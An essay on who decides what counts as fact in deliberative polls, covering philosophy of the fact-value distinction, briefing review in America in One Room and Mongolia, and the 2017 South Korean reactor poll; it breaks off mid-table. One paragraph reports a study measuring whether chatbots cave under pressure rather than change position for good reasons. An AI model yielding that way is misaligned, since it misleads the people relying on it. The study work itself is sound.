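# Who decides what counts as fact in deliberative polls and AI deliberation tools

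## Facts, values and claims that are both

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read a briefing document, talk in small groups and question experts. In similar exercises, newer tools use AI to rank the statements people submit in an online discussion, draft a text that a divided group might accept, or give participants information. AI companies have also asked members of the public what rules their models should follow.

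The people who run these exercises have to treat some statements as information and leave others for the participants to judge. A briefing on pensions can state the retirement age, but whether that age is too low is for the participants to decide. Philosophers call this the fact-value distinction. A factual claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false, and a value judgment is a statement about what is good, right, fair or more important. A false claim can still be factual, and *Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) gives "2 + 2 = 22" as an example.

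### Six sentences about dioxin

Dioxins are toxic pollutants, and governments have to decide how much to allow in the environment. Regulators have relied heavily on a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats the most toxic dioxin for two years. The long dispute over that study is the main example in Douglas (2000), *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. People arguing about the limit might make any of the following claims (the figure of 200 cancers is invented).

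| Sentence | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists confirmed cancer in the livers of nine rats on the middle dose. | Measurement | Another look at the slides |
| Dioxin causes liver cancer in rats. | Causal claim | A comparison of dosed and undosed rats that rules out other causes |
| Halving the limit would prevent 200 cancers over fifty years. | Projection | Nothing yet; critics can test the assumptions |
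| A dose is safe if animals given it show no statistically significant rise in tumours. | Definition | Nothing; people adopt it or they don't |
| The present limit keeps the risk of cancer acceptably low. | Judgment of acceptable risk | Evidence about the size of the risk, plus a decision about how much risk to accept |
| Protecting public health matters more than sparing industry the cost. | Value judgment | Argument about what matters |

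The measurement and the causal claim are factual, and the last sentence is a value judgment. The claims in between are harder to classify. A projection is a calculated estimate of the future that holds only under stated assumptions, so whoever chooses the assumptions affects the result. Under the definition, more doses count as safe when researchers use fewer rats, because a smaller study detects fewer increases. Toxicologists can estimate a risk, but somebody else has to decide what counts as "acceptably low". For chemicals that damage DNA, US agencies set that limit at one extra cancer per million lifetimes.

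The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls some of these hybrids "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. One example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Psychologists can test it, but first they have to decide whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or some kind of flourishing, and that is partly a decision about what makes a life go well. For public argument, the term needs to be broader, covering any statement that is partly factual but rests on a choice of definition, measure, assumption or emphasis that reflects values. In this broader sense, the projection, the definition and the judgment of acceptable risk can all be mixed claims.

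### Hume's gap

The classic argument for keeping facts and values apart comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morals move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the step. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual short version, that you can't deduce an "ought" from an "is". For example, the fact that dioxin causes cancer in rats doesn't imply anything about what the legal limit should be. To reach a conclusion about the limit, one has to add a value judgment as a premise, perhaps that governments ought to prevent cancers when the cost is modest.

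Value judgments don't follow deductively from facts, but people often take this to mean more than it does. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Alexandrova quotes, observes that scientific theories don't follow deductively from observations either. Observations still support theories, and facts may support value judgments in a similar way. For example, someone who learns what institutions do to orphans has a reason to think that attachment matters in a child's life.

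A much stronger doctrine developed around Hume's gap, which held that value judgments are subjective and lie outside reason. The economist Lionel Robbins held that where values are in question "there is no room for argument". Putnam (2002) argues against this doctrine in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Putnam's best-known example is the word "cruel", which a historian can use to describe a king and a parent can use to condemn a teacher. Philosophers call such words thick ethical concepts, in contrast to thin ones like "good" and "wrong".

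Defenders of a strict separation between facts and values have tried to split words like "cruel" into a factual part, roughly "causing deep suffering", and an attitude of disapproval. Putnam, who finds this approach in the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, replies that the factual part doesn't fit. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a youngster to stop a great talent from developing may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam thinks nobody can say which acts the word covers without using "cruel" or a synonym, or use the word well without being able to imagine the moral outlook behind it.

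Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the fact-value distinction but finds this argument too good to be true, because it starts from the uncontroversial premise that people use words like "cruel" and ends with a large conclusion about facts and values. The dispute matters less to someone editing a briefing than it might seem, because many loaded policy words are easier than "cruel" to separate into a factual claim and a value judgment. An editor can replace "safe" with a figure for the risk and let readers decide whether it is low enough.

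### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, so values would remain even if an editor took out every loaded word. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We'd want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Researchers make the same kind of choice when they set a significance level. A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is nothing to find, and the data don't determine whether to use 5 per cent or 1.

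One objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act decide whether to accept it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the same problem arises again. That does not seem to follow, because a forecaster can be 90 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence.

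Douglas argues, more convincingly, that the choices come before anyone has a probability to report. The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas finds the same risk in choosing methods and in recording and interpreting data.

Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides for the original study in 1978, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and reported a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven specialists still could not agree, despite using a new classification that was meant to be clearer, so they settled on the count of nine in the table above by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then set the limit too loosely, while one who calls them all malignant may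 impose needless costs on industry. It would help to hide the doses from the pathologists, but the two higher doses visibly poisoned the livers, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received them.

So even a measurement can depend on which error people would rather risk. In Douglas's account, values help scientists decide how to treat doubtful cases, but they are never evidence, so wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. Values make almost no difference when scientists are nearly certain, or when an error would hurt nobody outside a narrow field, such as the research on beams of atoms that Douglas mentions.

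### Which true facts to mention

A writer can also influence readers without stating anything doubtful. For example, the rats on the lowest dose of dioxin had no significant increase in tumours, which is reassuring. But the study had only fifty female rats at each dose and could not have detected an increase of one percentage point, which would mean a great many cancers in a population of millions. A reader who is told only the first fact will probably view the limit differently from a reader who is told both. Framing is the effect that the wording, naming or selection of true information has on how people judge a question. The stakes were large in this case because, according to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold below which dioxin does no harm allowed roughly a hundred times as much of it as countries that assumed no threshold.

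A fact-checker won't catch a slanted selection of facts, since every sentence in it may be correct. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, note that when reasonable people disagree, it is often about "which facts matter and how", and more facts don't end that kind of disagreement.

The usual remedy is balance, which means giving opposed sides comparable space and strength. Balance is a different aim from accuracy, although in a deliberative poll the same advisory group of stakeholders and experts may check a briefing for both. For example, a briefing on dioxin could spend a hundred words reporting that rats on the higher doses developed more liver tumours than undosed rats, and another hundred reporting, just as confidently, that no experiment has ever linked dioxin to tumours in rats. Both sides would get equal space, but the second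 claim is false. A good editor would replace it with that side's real argument, which is that the tumours may be a by-product of liver damage that occurs only above a certain dose, in which case a small enough dose would not cause them. A briefing that described the tumours correctly and left out this argument would be accurate but one-sided.

### A line without sharp edges

The distinction between facts and values is still useful, and Putnam never claimed otherwise. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, he separates distinctions from dichotomies. A dichotomy is supposed to sort every possible statement into one of two categories, whereas an ordinary distinction applies within a range, and it is no surprise that some cases fall outside it. Many statements fall well within the range of the fact-value distinction. "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" and "Abortion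 should be legal in most cases", both from the survey that Mettler and Mondak analysed, need quite different kinds of support, and a briefing that treated them alike would be a bad one.

One technique for the hard cases is to put the value-laden standard into an "if". "This dose is safe" becomes "If safe means a lifetime risk below one in a million, this dose is safe", and toxicologists can work on that without taking a side. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel held that scientists can use a value-laden standard without endorsing it, and Alexandrova offers this technique as the way to do so. She doesn't think it removes values from science, because there are far too many definitions to test them all, so someone still has to choose which are worth testing, and similar choices keep coming up during the research. That seems right about research, but the technique is still useful in a briefing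 because it lets participants see the choice and dispute it.

### Who draws the line

People also sort statements into fact and opinion in ways that suit them. This is a form of motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it supports what they already want or value. Mettler and Mondak used a 2019 survey in which Americans classified twelve statements as fact or opinion, and 45.7 per cent of respondents did no better than guessing. Many of the mistakes were partisan. The more warmly people felt towards their own party and the more coldly towards the other, the more they saw their own side as holding facts and the other side as holding opinions. Knowledge of politics reduced the random mistakes but left most of the partisan ones in place.

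People may classify statements along party lines partly to show support for their side. *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, from Reichman University, describes experiments in which some respondents could say whether they agreed with a statement, or whether it was accurate, before classifying it as fact or opinion. Their classifications were less partisan than other respondents' but no more correct.

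Anyone who wants to correct people's factual errors must first decide which of their beliefs are claims of fact, and values may guide that decision without the person noticing. Handing the decision to a neutral judge doesn't help much, because people's values also affect whom they choose as judge. UPI (2010) reported on research by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and two colleagues, who found that people were much more likely to see a scientist with elite credentials as an expert when the scientist's position matched their own cultural values.

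Even the fact-opinion survey has this problem on a small scale. Its answer key listed "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017" as a statement of fact, and a critic objected that "significant" is a matter of opinion. Mettler and Mondak conceded that the item was borderline but kept it as a fact because ISIS had lost 95 per cent of its territory by the end of that year. They added that only seven of the 129 respondents who matched the key on the other eleven statements called this one an opinion. That evidence still depends on the key, which was used to select the 129.

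Software that sorts disagreements into factual and moral ones also needs some kind of key, as do researchers who grade AI models. Vishwarupe and colleagues wanted to measure whether a chatbot that changes its position under pressure does so for good reasons or simply gives in. At first, their three annotators disagreed too often about why the chatbot had changed its position. The team tightened the rules, partly by telling annotators to record doubtful cases as giving in, and agreement then passed the level the team had set in advance. This shows that three people could apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are neutral. The team acknowledges this and warns that a rubric written by machine-learning researchers and philosophers will encode the standards of those two groups.

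Putnam describes a similar circle in the foundations of science. Scientists prefer theories that are simple, coherent and good at prediction, and the evidence that such theories tend to be true comes from records that people select and interpret by those same standards. Putnam thinks this circular support is justification enough for most of us. It probably is for a claim about how many rats are in a cage, but it is less reassuring when the opposing sides in a dispute don't trust the same records or experts.

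Alexandrova's more practical proposal for mixed claims is to make the hidden value judgments explicit, check whether the result holds when those judgments change, and consult the relevant parties. The check can settle many disputes. For instance, all three readings of the rat slides showed more tumours at the higher doses, so the choice of pathologists doesn't affect that conclusion. Where the result does change with the values, the answer depends on the consultation, and somebody has to decide who the relevant parties are.

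## How a deliberative poll vets its briefing

In a deliberative poll, the organisers choose the people who check the facts. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. According to Helena's *America in One Room*, he wanted to improve on American presidential primaries, which he considered unrepresentative and too dependent on sound bites. An ordinary poll records what people think when most of them have paid little attention to an issue. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) ask instead "What would the public really think about an issue" if people had the time and opportunity to consider it in depth. Fishkin's shorthand, quoted in The American Interest's *What I Learned from Listening to Americans Deliberate* (2019), is what people would conclude "under good conditions".

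The Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025), Fishkin's centre at Stanford, counted 160 earlier projects in its report on a poll of Pennsylvania voters. Governments and companies have also used the method, including for advice on unfinished nuclear reactors in South Korea and, with money from AI companies, on AI. Two American polls show how it works. The National Issues Convention gathered about 460 people in Austin, Texas, in January 1996, and public television broadcast parts of it. America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to a resort near Dallas in September 2019, and all but three stayed to the end.

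### From the first survey to the last

A deliberative poll starts like any other poll. A survey organisation interviews a random sample before anyone in it has seen material from the project. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, did this for both American polls.

The organisers prepare the briefing document. In 2019 they chose immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy as their five topics, largely from an earlier survey about what the public wanted the presidential candidates to discuss. They then collected 47 specific proposals on these topics that candidates or other policymakers were already promoting. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* says policy experts from both parties prepared the document. It gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory group reviewed it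 before the participants received it.

At the event, the organisers randomly divided the sample into groups of about 13 people, each with a trained moderator. Each group spent 90 minutes on each topic, starting with a short video based on the booklet, and then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with different views. The experts answered these questions in a session for the whole sample. Nobody voted or tried to reach a consensus. On the last day, the participants confidentially filled in the first questionnaire again, rating each proposal from 0 to 10.

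Fishkin and colleagues expect this arrangement to weaken motivated reasoning. They rely on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning towards a conclusion one wants from reasoning towards an accurate one. People are more likely to aim for accuracy when they expect to have to justify their judgments to others, as they do in the small groups.

A control group of 844 voters stayed at home and answered the same questionnaires at about the same times. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) states that both groups received the briefing. Fishkin and colleagues, who ran the study, say the control group did not, so it can't show the effect of reading the briefing alone.

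### Who checks the briefing

Helena, the organisation that convened America in One Room, also recruited the poll's advisory group, whose 15 members came from across the political spectrum. Fishkin and colleagues say the group's job was to vet the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and that subject experts with opposing views also vetted them. For a 1996 deliberative poll, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Barbara Jordan and the Republican Bill Frenzel, oversaw the review. A politically mixed group is a sensible safeguard because people are more likely to regard someone as an expert if that person shares their values.

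The organisers' accounts of the 2019 review mention neither a veto nor any procedure for settling disagreements about facts. The booklet's layout suggests how editors could avoid needing such a procedure. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* says the booklet contains "background analysis" and competing arguments for and against the proposals. Editors could put a claim in the background if every reviewer accepted it, and otherwise cut it or move it to the arguments, where it would be presented as one side's view.

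If editors do work this way, a claim counts as background when the reviewers agree on it. Their agreement will usually match the truth, but not always. One stubborn reviewer could turn a well-established finding into one side's argument, and a mistake that all 15 reviewers share would be treated as background. The choice of reviewers therefore matters even if all of them are honest and careful.

The review also makes a briefing more authoritative. In a separate 2019 poll on immigration, *Policy Options*, from the University of Houston's Hobby School, told participants that expert advisers from across the political spectrum had considered the issues. A participant who reads this has some reason to trust the pages that follow and less reason to check them.

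The 2019 organisers paid attention to framing as well as accuracy. Larry Diamond, a Stanford political scientist who ran the poll with Fishkin, has said the materials avoided the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama", so that people would judge the proposals without thinking of their party first.

### One proposal, phrase by phrase

One of the most disputed proposals in 2019 illustrates the division between background and argument. It would have extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to everybody. The questionnaire asked about the proposal and, separately, about an argument against it.

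| Words in the questionnaire | Presented as | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone would be "automatically enrolled" | The proposal | A policy for participants to judge |
| "in a more generous version of Medicare" | Background, describing the proposal | Mixed: benefits can be compared, but "generous" sounds like praise |
| Healthcare like Medicare for everyone "will require increasing the debt" | Argument against | Projection, which depends on future taxes and medical prices |
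| "to impossible levels" | Argument against | Mixed: it depends on how much debt one thinks a country can bear |

The organisers asked people how far they agreed with the argument about debt, without marking it as right or wrong. Average agreement rose from 5.5 to 5.9 on the ten-point scale. They treated other predictions the same way, including the claims that a wealth tax would make many rich people leave the country and that checks by employers would deter illegal immigration. Economists can study both claims, and neither is a value judgment.

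The organisers of this poll treated only things like existing laws and official figures as settled fact. Participants judged predictions about what a policy would do, as well as questions of value, such as what is fair. This cautious rule keeps the organisers out of most economic disputes, but it also means that a well-supported prediction and a weak one can appear side by side as arguments of equal standing.

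Even the settled part requires choices of wording. The questionnaire described DACA, which began in 2012, as an immigration programme that "protects people who were brought to the US as children" by parents who had entered illegally. An opponent might have written that it lets people without legal status stay and work. Both descriptions are true, but they would probably get different responses. Another item proposed more visas for low-skilled workers in "industries that need them". Farmers may well say they need foreign workers, while a trade union may answer that farmers should raise wages instead.

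This wording can't by itself explain why opinions changed during the weekend, because participants and the control group saw the same words before and after. It could still have raised or lowered support in both surveys. The questionnaire also went out with a plainer error, a reference to the "2014 Paris Agreement", which governments adopted in December 2015.

### When a participant says something false

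Moderators don't correct participants. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide*, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) used in a trial of deliberation methods, forbids them to say "This is false" because a moderator who corrects a participant has joined the discussion. Other participants usually make the correction. If they don't, and the point is important, the moderator may point participants to the relevant page of the discussion materials and ask for further comments. If the materials don't cover it, the moderator can suggest it as a question for the experts. Moderators may not introduce information of their own.

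This gives the briefing a lot of influence, since it is the only source of facts a moderator can point to. The experts are a limited check on it. In the AHRQ trial, each group wrote two questions and could expect an answer to one, from at least two experts who spoke for about two minutes each. That is enough time to clear up a misunderstanding about the law, but hardly enough to explain why two groups of researchers get different results. In America in One Room, groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers, who replied during the event.

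### Questions with a right answer

The researchers who run a deliberative poll do commit themselves to certain facts when they write the survey's knowledge questions, because they decide which answer counts as correct. They take these questions from the topics under discussion. Siu, in *Deliberative Polling on Immigration*, lists five of the questions from 2019 with their answers. One was "About how many undocumented immigrants are in the US?", with 10 million as the correct answer. The share of participants who got it right rose from 20.5 per cent before the event to 74 per cent afterwards.

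Researchers measure the overall gain by subtracting the average share of correct answers before the event from the average share after it. In 2019 the participants' average score on seven questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent, a gain of 14 points. The control group gained one point, perhaps from following the news or looking up answers after the first survey, so about 13 points can be attributed to the event.

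If the seven questions count equally, the one about undocumented immigrants accounted for more than half of this average gain. Participants improved by only 3 points on a question about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, although they had spent a session on health care.

The designated answer to the immigration question, 10 million, is also an estimate. Nobody can count undocumented immigrants directly, so researchers usually estimate the whole foreign-born population and subtract the people who are there legally. At the time, most such estimates were between 10 and 12 million. Fazel-Zarandi, Feinstein and Kaplan modelled arrivals and departures instead, and in 2018 they published an estimate of about 22 million, which other demographers disputed. Ten million was a defensible answer, but the question tested whether participants knew the figure that most experts accept,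 so a participant who had read the dissenting paper and believed it would have scored zero.

### What people changed their minds about

Opinions moved a good deal in 2019, while the control group's hardly moved. These are some of the larger shifts.

| Proposal | Support in the whole sample | Party that moved most |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 45% to 25% | Republicans, 79% to 40% |
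| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 47% to 74% | Republicans, 23% to 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 35% to 25% | Republicans, 68% to 48% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54% to 39% | Democrats, 83% to 59% |
| Give every newborn child a government bond | 43% to 13% | Democrats, 61% to 21% |

Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On these, most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion took opposite sides, and at least 15 per cent of each party chose the most extreme rating. The two parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26. They ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investments in infrastructure and renewable energy.

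The Center for Deliberative Democracy takes the general movement towards centrist proposals as a sign that deliberation can soften partisan divisions. But the movement may instead have come from the briefing booklet. Policy experts from both parties prepared it, and such experts tend to like trade agreements and tax credits more than either party's most committed voters do. A review by Democrats and Republicans protects against a slant towards one party, but it may miss a slant that the experts of both parties share.

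An expert panel can include members of both political camps and still leave out one side of an issue, as may have happened in the immigration session. Siu names three experts on the panel. Frank Sharry founded America's Voice, which campaigns for immigrants' rights. Tim Kane, of the conservative-leaning Hoover Institution, later published a book arguing that immigration makes the United States stronger. Theresa Cardinal Brown worked for the Bipartisan Policy Center, which looks for compromises between the parties. Participants who wanted much less immigration may have found nobody on that panel who clearly agreed with them. Afterwards, opinion had moved in a more welcoming direction on nearly every immigration proposal. This doesn't show that the panel caused the change, since participants had also talked in small groups and heard presidential candidates.

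### The quarrel over 1996

The National Issues Convention also changed some opinions, though several prominent pollsters were unimpressed. Support for a flat income tax fell from 44 to 30 per cent, and the share of participants who thought economic pressure was the biggest problem facing families rose from 36 to 51 per cent.

Warren Mitofsky, who had developed exit polls for American television, doubted that the people who went to Austin could represent the country. Only about half of the first survey's respondents went, and people who give up a weekend to talk about politics may differ from those who don't. Fishkin usually replies that researchers can compare the two groups, because both answered the first questionnaire. This comparison can show differences in age, party and initial opinions, but not whether the people who came were more willing to change their minds. The problem remained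 in 2019, when 2,741 eligible people completed the first questionnaire and 526 went to Dallas. Not all the others refused, since the organisers planned for only about 500.

Daniel Merkle, who reviewed the convention for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1996, questioned whether deliberation had caused the changes. People who have been flown to Texas and put in front of television cameras may behave differently just because of the attention. The control group in 2019 rules out news events and the effect of answering the same questions twice, because both groups experienced those. But it doesn't rule out the effect of attention, because only the participants got the trip and the cameras.

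Everett Carll Ladd, who directed the Roper Center, an archive of opinion polls, called the method "flawed science and dubious democracy" in the title of an article. He thought that citizens already deliberate in their own way over months and years, and saw no reason to treat the conclusions of one organised weekend as a truer public opinion. Fishkin and colleagues answer that in everyday life people mostly discuss politics with those who already agree with them, and have little reason to study an issue because each has only one vote among millions. They are probably right about everyday talk, but that doesn't make a weekend with one booklet neutral. Ladd's objection is strongest where the public has no say in who writes the booklet.

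Similar doubts came up after a 2021 poll on climate and energy, when members of a webinar audience asked how the organisers knew that their materials weren't biased. Stanford replied that experts with different views had vetted them and that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants". Of the participants, 83 per cent had found the briefing valuable for clarifying their positions, as had 80 per cent of Republicans. These ratings are some evidence against a crude partisan slant, which Republicans would probably have noticed and resented. They are weak evidence of balance, because readers can find a one-sided booklet valuable and can't notice the omission of an argument they have never heard. The organisers also asked participants directly whether the materials were balanced, but participants couldn't take such omissions into account when answering that question either.

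### Reading without talking

If the briefing caused most of the change in opinion, any slant in it would be a serious problem. An ordinary deliberative poll makes this hard to tell, since participants read, talk, listen to experts and meet strangers all in the same few days. If people really think an issue through, their answers to related questions should fit together better afterwards. Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Nick Allum tested this on a set of British deliberative polls in *A Different Take on the Deliberative Poll* (2005). They found the effect on some issues but not consistently, which makes it harder to assume that every change of opinion comes from better reasoning.

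Fishkin and colleagues reply that studies that isolated the parts of the method found little or no change among people who received only information. They also cite research in which corrections "backfired" and made partisans more certain of their views. Later experiments have rarely found such an effect, which weakens that part of the reply.

The AHRQ trial was a larger test of the difference between reading and deliberating. It covered the use of medical evidence in health care, with case studies on stomach surgery for obesity and choosing a hospital. According to AHRQ's *Use of Deliberative Methods to Enhance Public Engagement* (2012), researchers planned to assign 1,296 people in four parts of the country to one of four deliberation methods or to a control group that only read the materials. One method was online deliberative polling, with 288 people in groups of 12 meeting for five hours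 in total. The most intensive method was a citizens' panel, with 24 people in each group.

The methods made very different demands, and few people would have agreed to all of them, so each volunteer named at least two they would accept. The researchers then randomly assigned each volunteer to one of these or to the control group. When comparing two methods, they used only people who had been willing to do either, to avoid comparing, say, people who could spare several days with people who could spare only an evening. The volunteers came from market research firms' databases, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, so they were not the random sample that a deliberative poll normally requires.

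Kristin Carman and colleagues published the results in 2015. The 961 people who deliberated learned more about medical evidence than the 377 who only read, and their attitudes to its use changed more. Each of the four deliberation methods did better than reading on at least one measure of knowledge or attitudes.

So discussion adds something to a briefing. But the trial can't rule out that the briefing has an effect by itself, because everyone received the reading materials. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a poll of more than 700 Californians, was better designed to test this, with one control group that saw a video briefing and another that did not.

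A slanted briefing could do harm even if reading it alone had little effect. In America in One Room, the moderators tried to take each group through the competing arguments in the booklet, and the groups wrote their questions for the experts after that discussion. An argument missing from the booklet was therefore less likely to come up. Most of a slanted briefing's effect could come through the discussion, and researchers comparing people who only read the briefing with people who also discussed it would attribute that effect to deliberation.

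### Mongolia writes the method into law

In most countries a deliberative poll is optional, and its organisers can arrange the review of the briefing as they like. Since February 2017, however, Mongolian law has required a deliberative poll on any constitutional amendment before parliament considers it. The law followed a local poll in 2015, in which 317 residents of the capital, Ulaanbaatar, ranked fourteen building projects.

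The law puts the whole process under an advisory committee of eight neutral members with backgrounds in research, business or non-governmental organisations. The committee develops the questionnaire, selects the experts who assist the participants and reports the results to parliament, while a professional survey organisation must draw the sample. The same eight people therefore control both the questions and much of the information that participants use to answer them.

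In April 2017, 669 Mongolians met in the Government Palace for the first poll under the law. Support fell most for two proposals, a second chamber of parliament and an indirectly elected president. Each was a favourite of one of the two main parties, and parliament did not take up either.

For the 2019 advisory group, Helena looked for people with opposing political views, who could be expected to notice each other's bias, whereas Mongolia's law requires neutral committee members. Somebody must therefore first judge whether each candidate is neutral. That may be harder than finding a Democrat and a Republican, especially when Mongolia's two main parties are promoting rival amendments.

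## The South Korean reactor poll of 2017

In 2017 the South Korean government ran a deliberative poll in which the opposing sides wrote much of the briefing. The poll asked whether to finish Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two nuclear reactors under construction near Ulsan. Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap them while running for president, and he suspended the work after taking office in May. By then the project was 28.8 per cent complete and had cost about $1.4 billion, according to Participedia, and local people were expecting jobs from it. Faced with protests, Moon put the question to a sample of citizens.

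Fishkin supported the plan. In *Why deliberative polling?*, published in Korea JoongAng Daily, he wrote that the choice raised questions of value, which technocrats should not settle by applying their own values. He recommended that an advisory group review the briefing, as is usual, but the organisers chose a different procedure.

The government appointed a committee of nine to run the poll. A lawyer chaired it, and the other members came from the humanities and social sciences, science and technology, survey research and conflict management. According to the environmental group FoE Japan (2018), the committee included no experts who were for or against nuclear power. Those experts took part through two delegations. The Korea Atomic Industrial Forum and the Korean Nuclear Society led the one in favor of finishing the reactors, and a coalition of civic and environmental groups led the one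 against.

Much of what is known about the negotiations comes from a day-by-day log written from the pro-reactor side, *신고리 5,6호기 건설 중단부터 건설 재개 결정까지* (2017). 20,006 people completed a telephone survey, and 5,981 of them were willing to take part in the poll. The organisers drew 500 of these at random, in proportion to sex, age and opinion on the reactors, so that the sample would not start out leaning towards one side. 471 people completed the process.

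### Seventy pages by three authors

On 28 September the participants received a 70-page sourcebook, which served as the briefing document. The committee wrote the first two chapters, one on the procedure and one on the science of nuclear power and its history in Korea. Each side then wrote a chapter arguing its case. The printers reversed the order of the two sides' chapters in a random half of the copies, so that neither side would gain from coming first.

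Participants could also watch eleven online lectures, one about the process and five from each side. They then met in Cheonan, south of Seoul, from 13 to 15 October. In each session they heard both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and then questioned the speakers. The two sides took turns speaking first, but here everybody heard them in the same order. The pro-reactor side gave the last presentation before the final survey.

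This arrangement showed participants which chapters were background and which were argument. A participant who opened the third chapter knew that an interested party had written it. The committee also had to find wording that both sides could accept for only two chapters, its own. According to the log, the anti-nuclear side still called parts of those chapters biased, the committee agreed to revise them, and the pro-reactor side objected to the revision.

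### Checking only the numbers

The committee commissioned a panel of experts to confirm every numerical claim in the sourcebook. No neutral person reviewed the arguments without numbers. The two sides read and criticised each other's drafts, but neither could insist that the other make changes. Participedia is therefore slightly wrong to say that arguments without numbers got no review at all.

The rule is attractive because an expert can quickly compare a figure with its source without taking a position on nuclear power. The two sides submitted their first drafts on 30 August, which left about four weeks for the whole review. The nine experts covered nuclear safety, the environment, economics, alternative energy and geology, and they probably could not have agreed on every argument in all five fields in that time.

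However, the rule is a crude way to separate facts from values, because it sorts claims by whether they contain a figure, and many factual claims don't. For example, the anti-nuclear side wrote that Finland had found the containment building of this type of reactor unsuitable under Finnish safety standards. One could settle that by asking the Finnish regulator. The Korean Nuclear Society's *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017), a press release about the sourcebook, gives the pro-reactor side's reply. It says that the Finnish project ended because the buyer ran short of money, and that Finland requires a double containment building while the Korean design follows American rules, with a single reinforced one. Both accounts could be true. A participant would mostly want to know whether the second wall makes people safer, but the panel had no number to check on that question.

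An accurate claim can also mislead readers who lack a second figure to interpret it. The anti-nuclear side reported that 91.7 per cent of voters in Yeongdeok, a possible site for new reactors, had rejected them. The Society replied that opponents of the reactors had organised the vote and that fewer than a third of the electorate took part. The anti-nuclear side also said tests had found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the urine of a five-year-old living near another plant. The Society didn't deny this, but said the highest dose any resident received from tritium was less than a thousandth of the legal limit. A panel that checks only whether the stated figures are correct won't ask for the additional figures readers need.

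The anti-nuclear side put the five-year rise in the cost of nuclear power at 26 per cent in the sourcebook and at 72 per cent in a video lecture. Figures from the Korean power exchange, which the Society reprinted, suggest that the difference could come from the choice of starting year. The price paid for a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity was 39 won in 2013, 55 won in 2014 and 68 won in 2016, so the increase to 2016 is 74 per cent from 2013 and 24 per cent from 2014. The Society's more basic objection was that these prices aren't costs. The state power company adjusts them to even out the finances of its generating companies.

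The rule may also encourage vagueness, because an advocate needs the panel's approval to write that nuclear power is "30 per cent cheaper" but not to write that it is "far cheaper".

### Objections in the margin

The two sides also agreed on what to do when they could not settle a dispute over a passage. According to the Society, the passage's author would print the other side's objection as a note beside the text. This is a good idea, because nobody has to decide who is right, and participants can see that somebody disputes a claim and why. In the American booklet of 2019, a reviewer's objection might have removed a claim from the background without the participants knowing.

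The agreement works only if the notes are printed. The Society said the pro-reactor side had raised 19 objections to the anti-nuclear chapter, of which the anti-nuclear authors accepted 2, printed 5 as notes and left out 12. It said its own side had accepted or printed all the objections it received. The Society was a party to the dispute, so its count is best treated as an accusation. It also described the 12 remaining passages as false, which is too strong because many of the objections it published concern assumptions or emphasis.

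Still, nobody seems to have been able to enforce the agreement. An author has an obvious reason to leave out an awkward note, and a hostile reviewer could overload a chapter with objections. The log includes a complaint that the anti-nuclear side sent in ten pages of comments on the other chapter when the limit was three. The committee might have prevented both problems by giving each side a fixed allowance of notes and printing them without asking the author.

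### Four disputed passages

The Society's press release quotes the passages it objected to, which makes it possible to see what the two sides were really arguing about.

| Anti-nuclear chapter | Nuclear Society's objection | Mainly a dispute over |
|---|---|---|
| The world built 27 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000–2015 | It built 54 gigawatts | Definition |
| Evacuating the area around the Kori plant would take more than 22 hours | It would take 5.5 hours | Assumptions |
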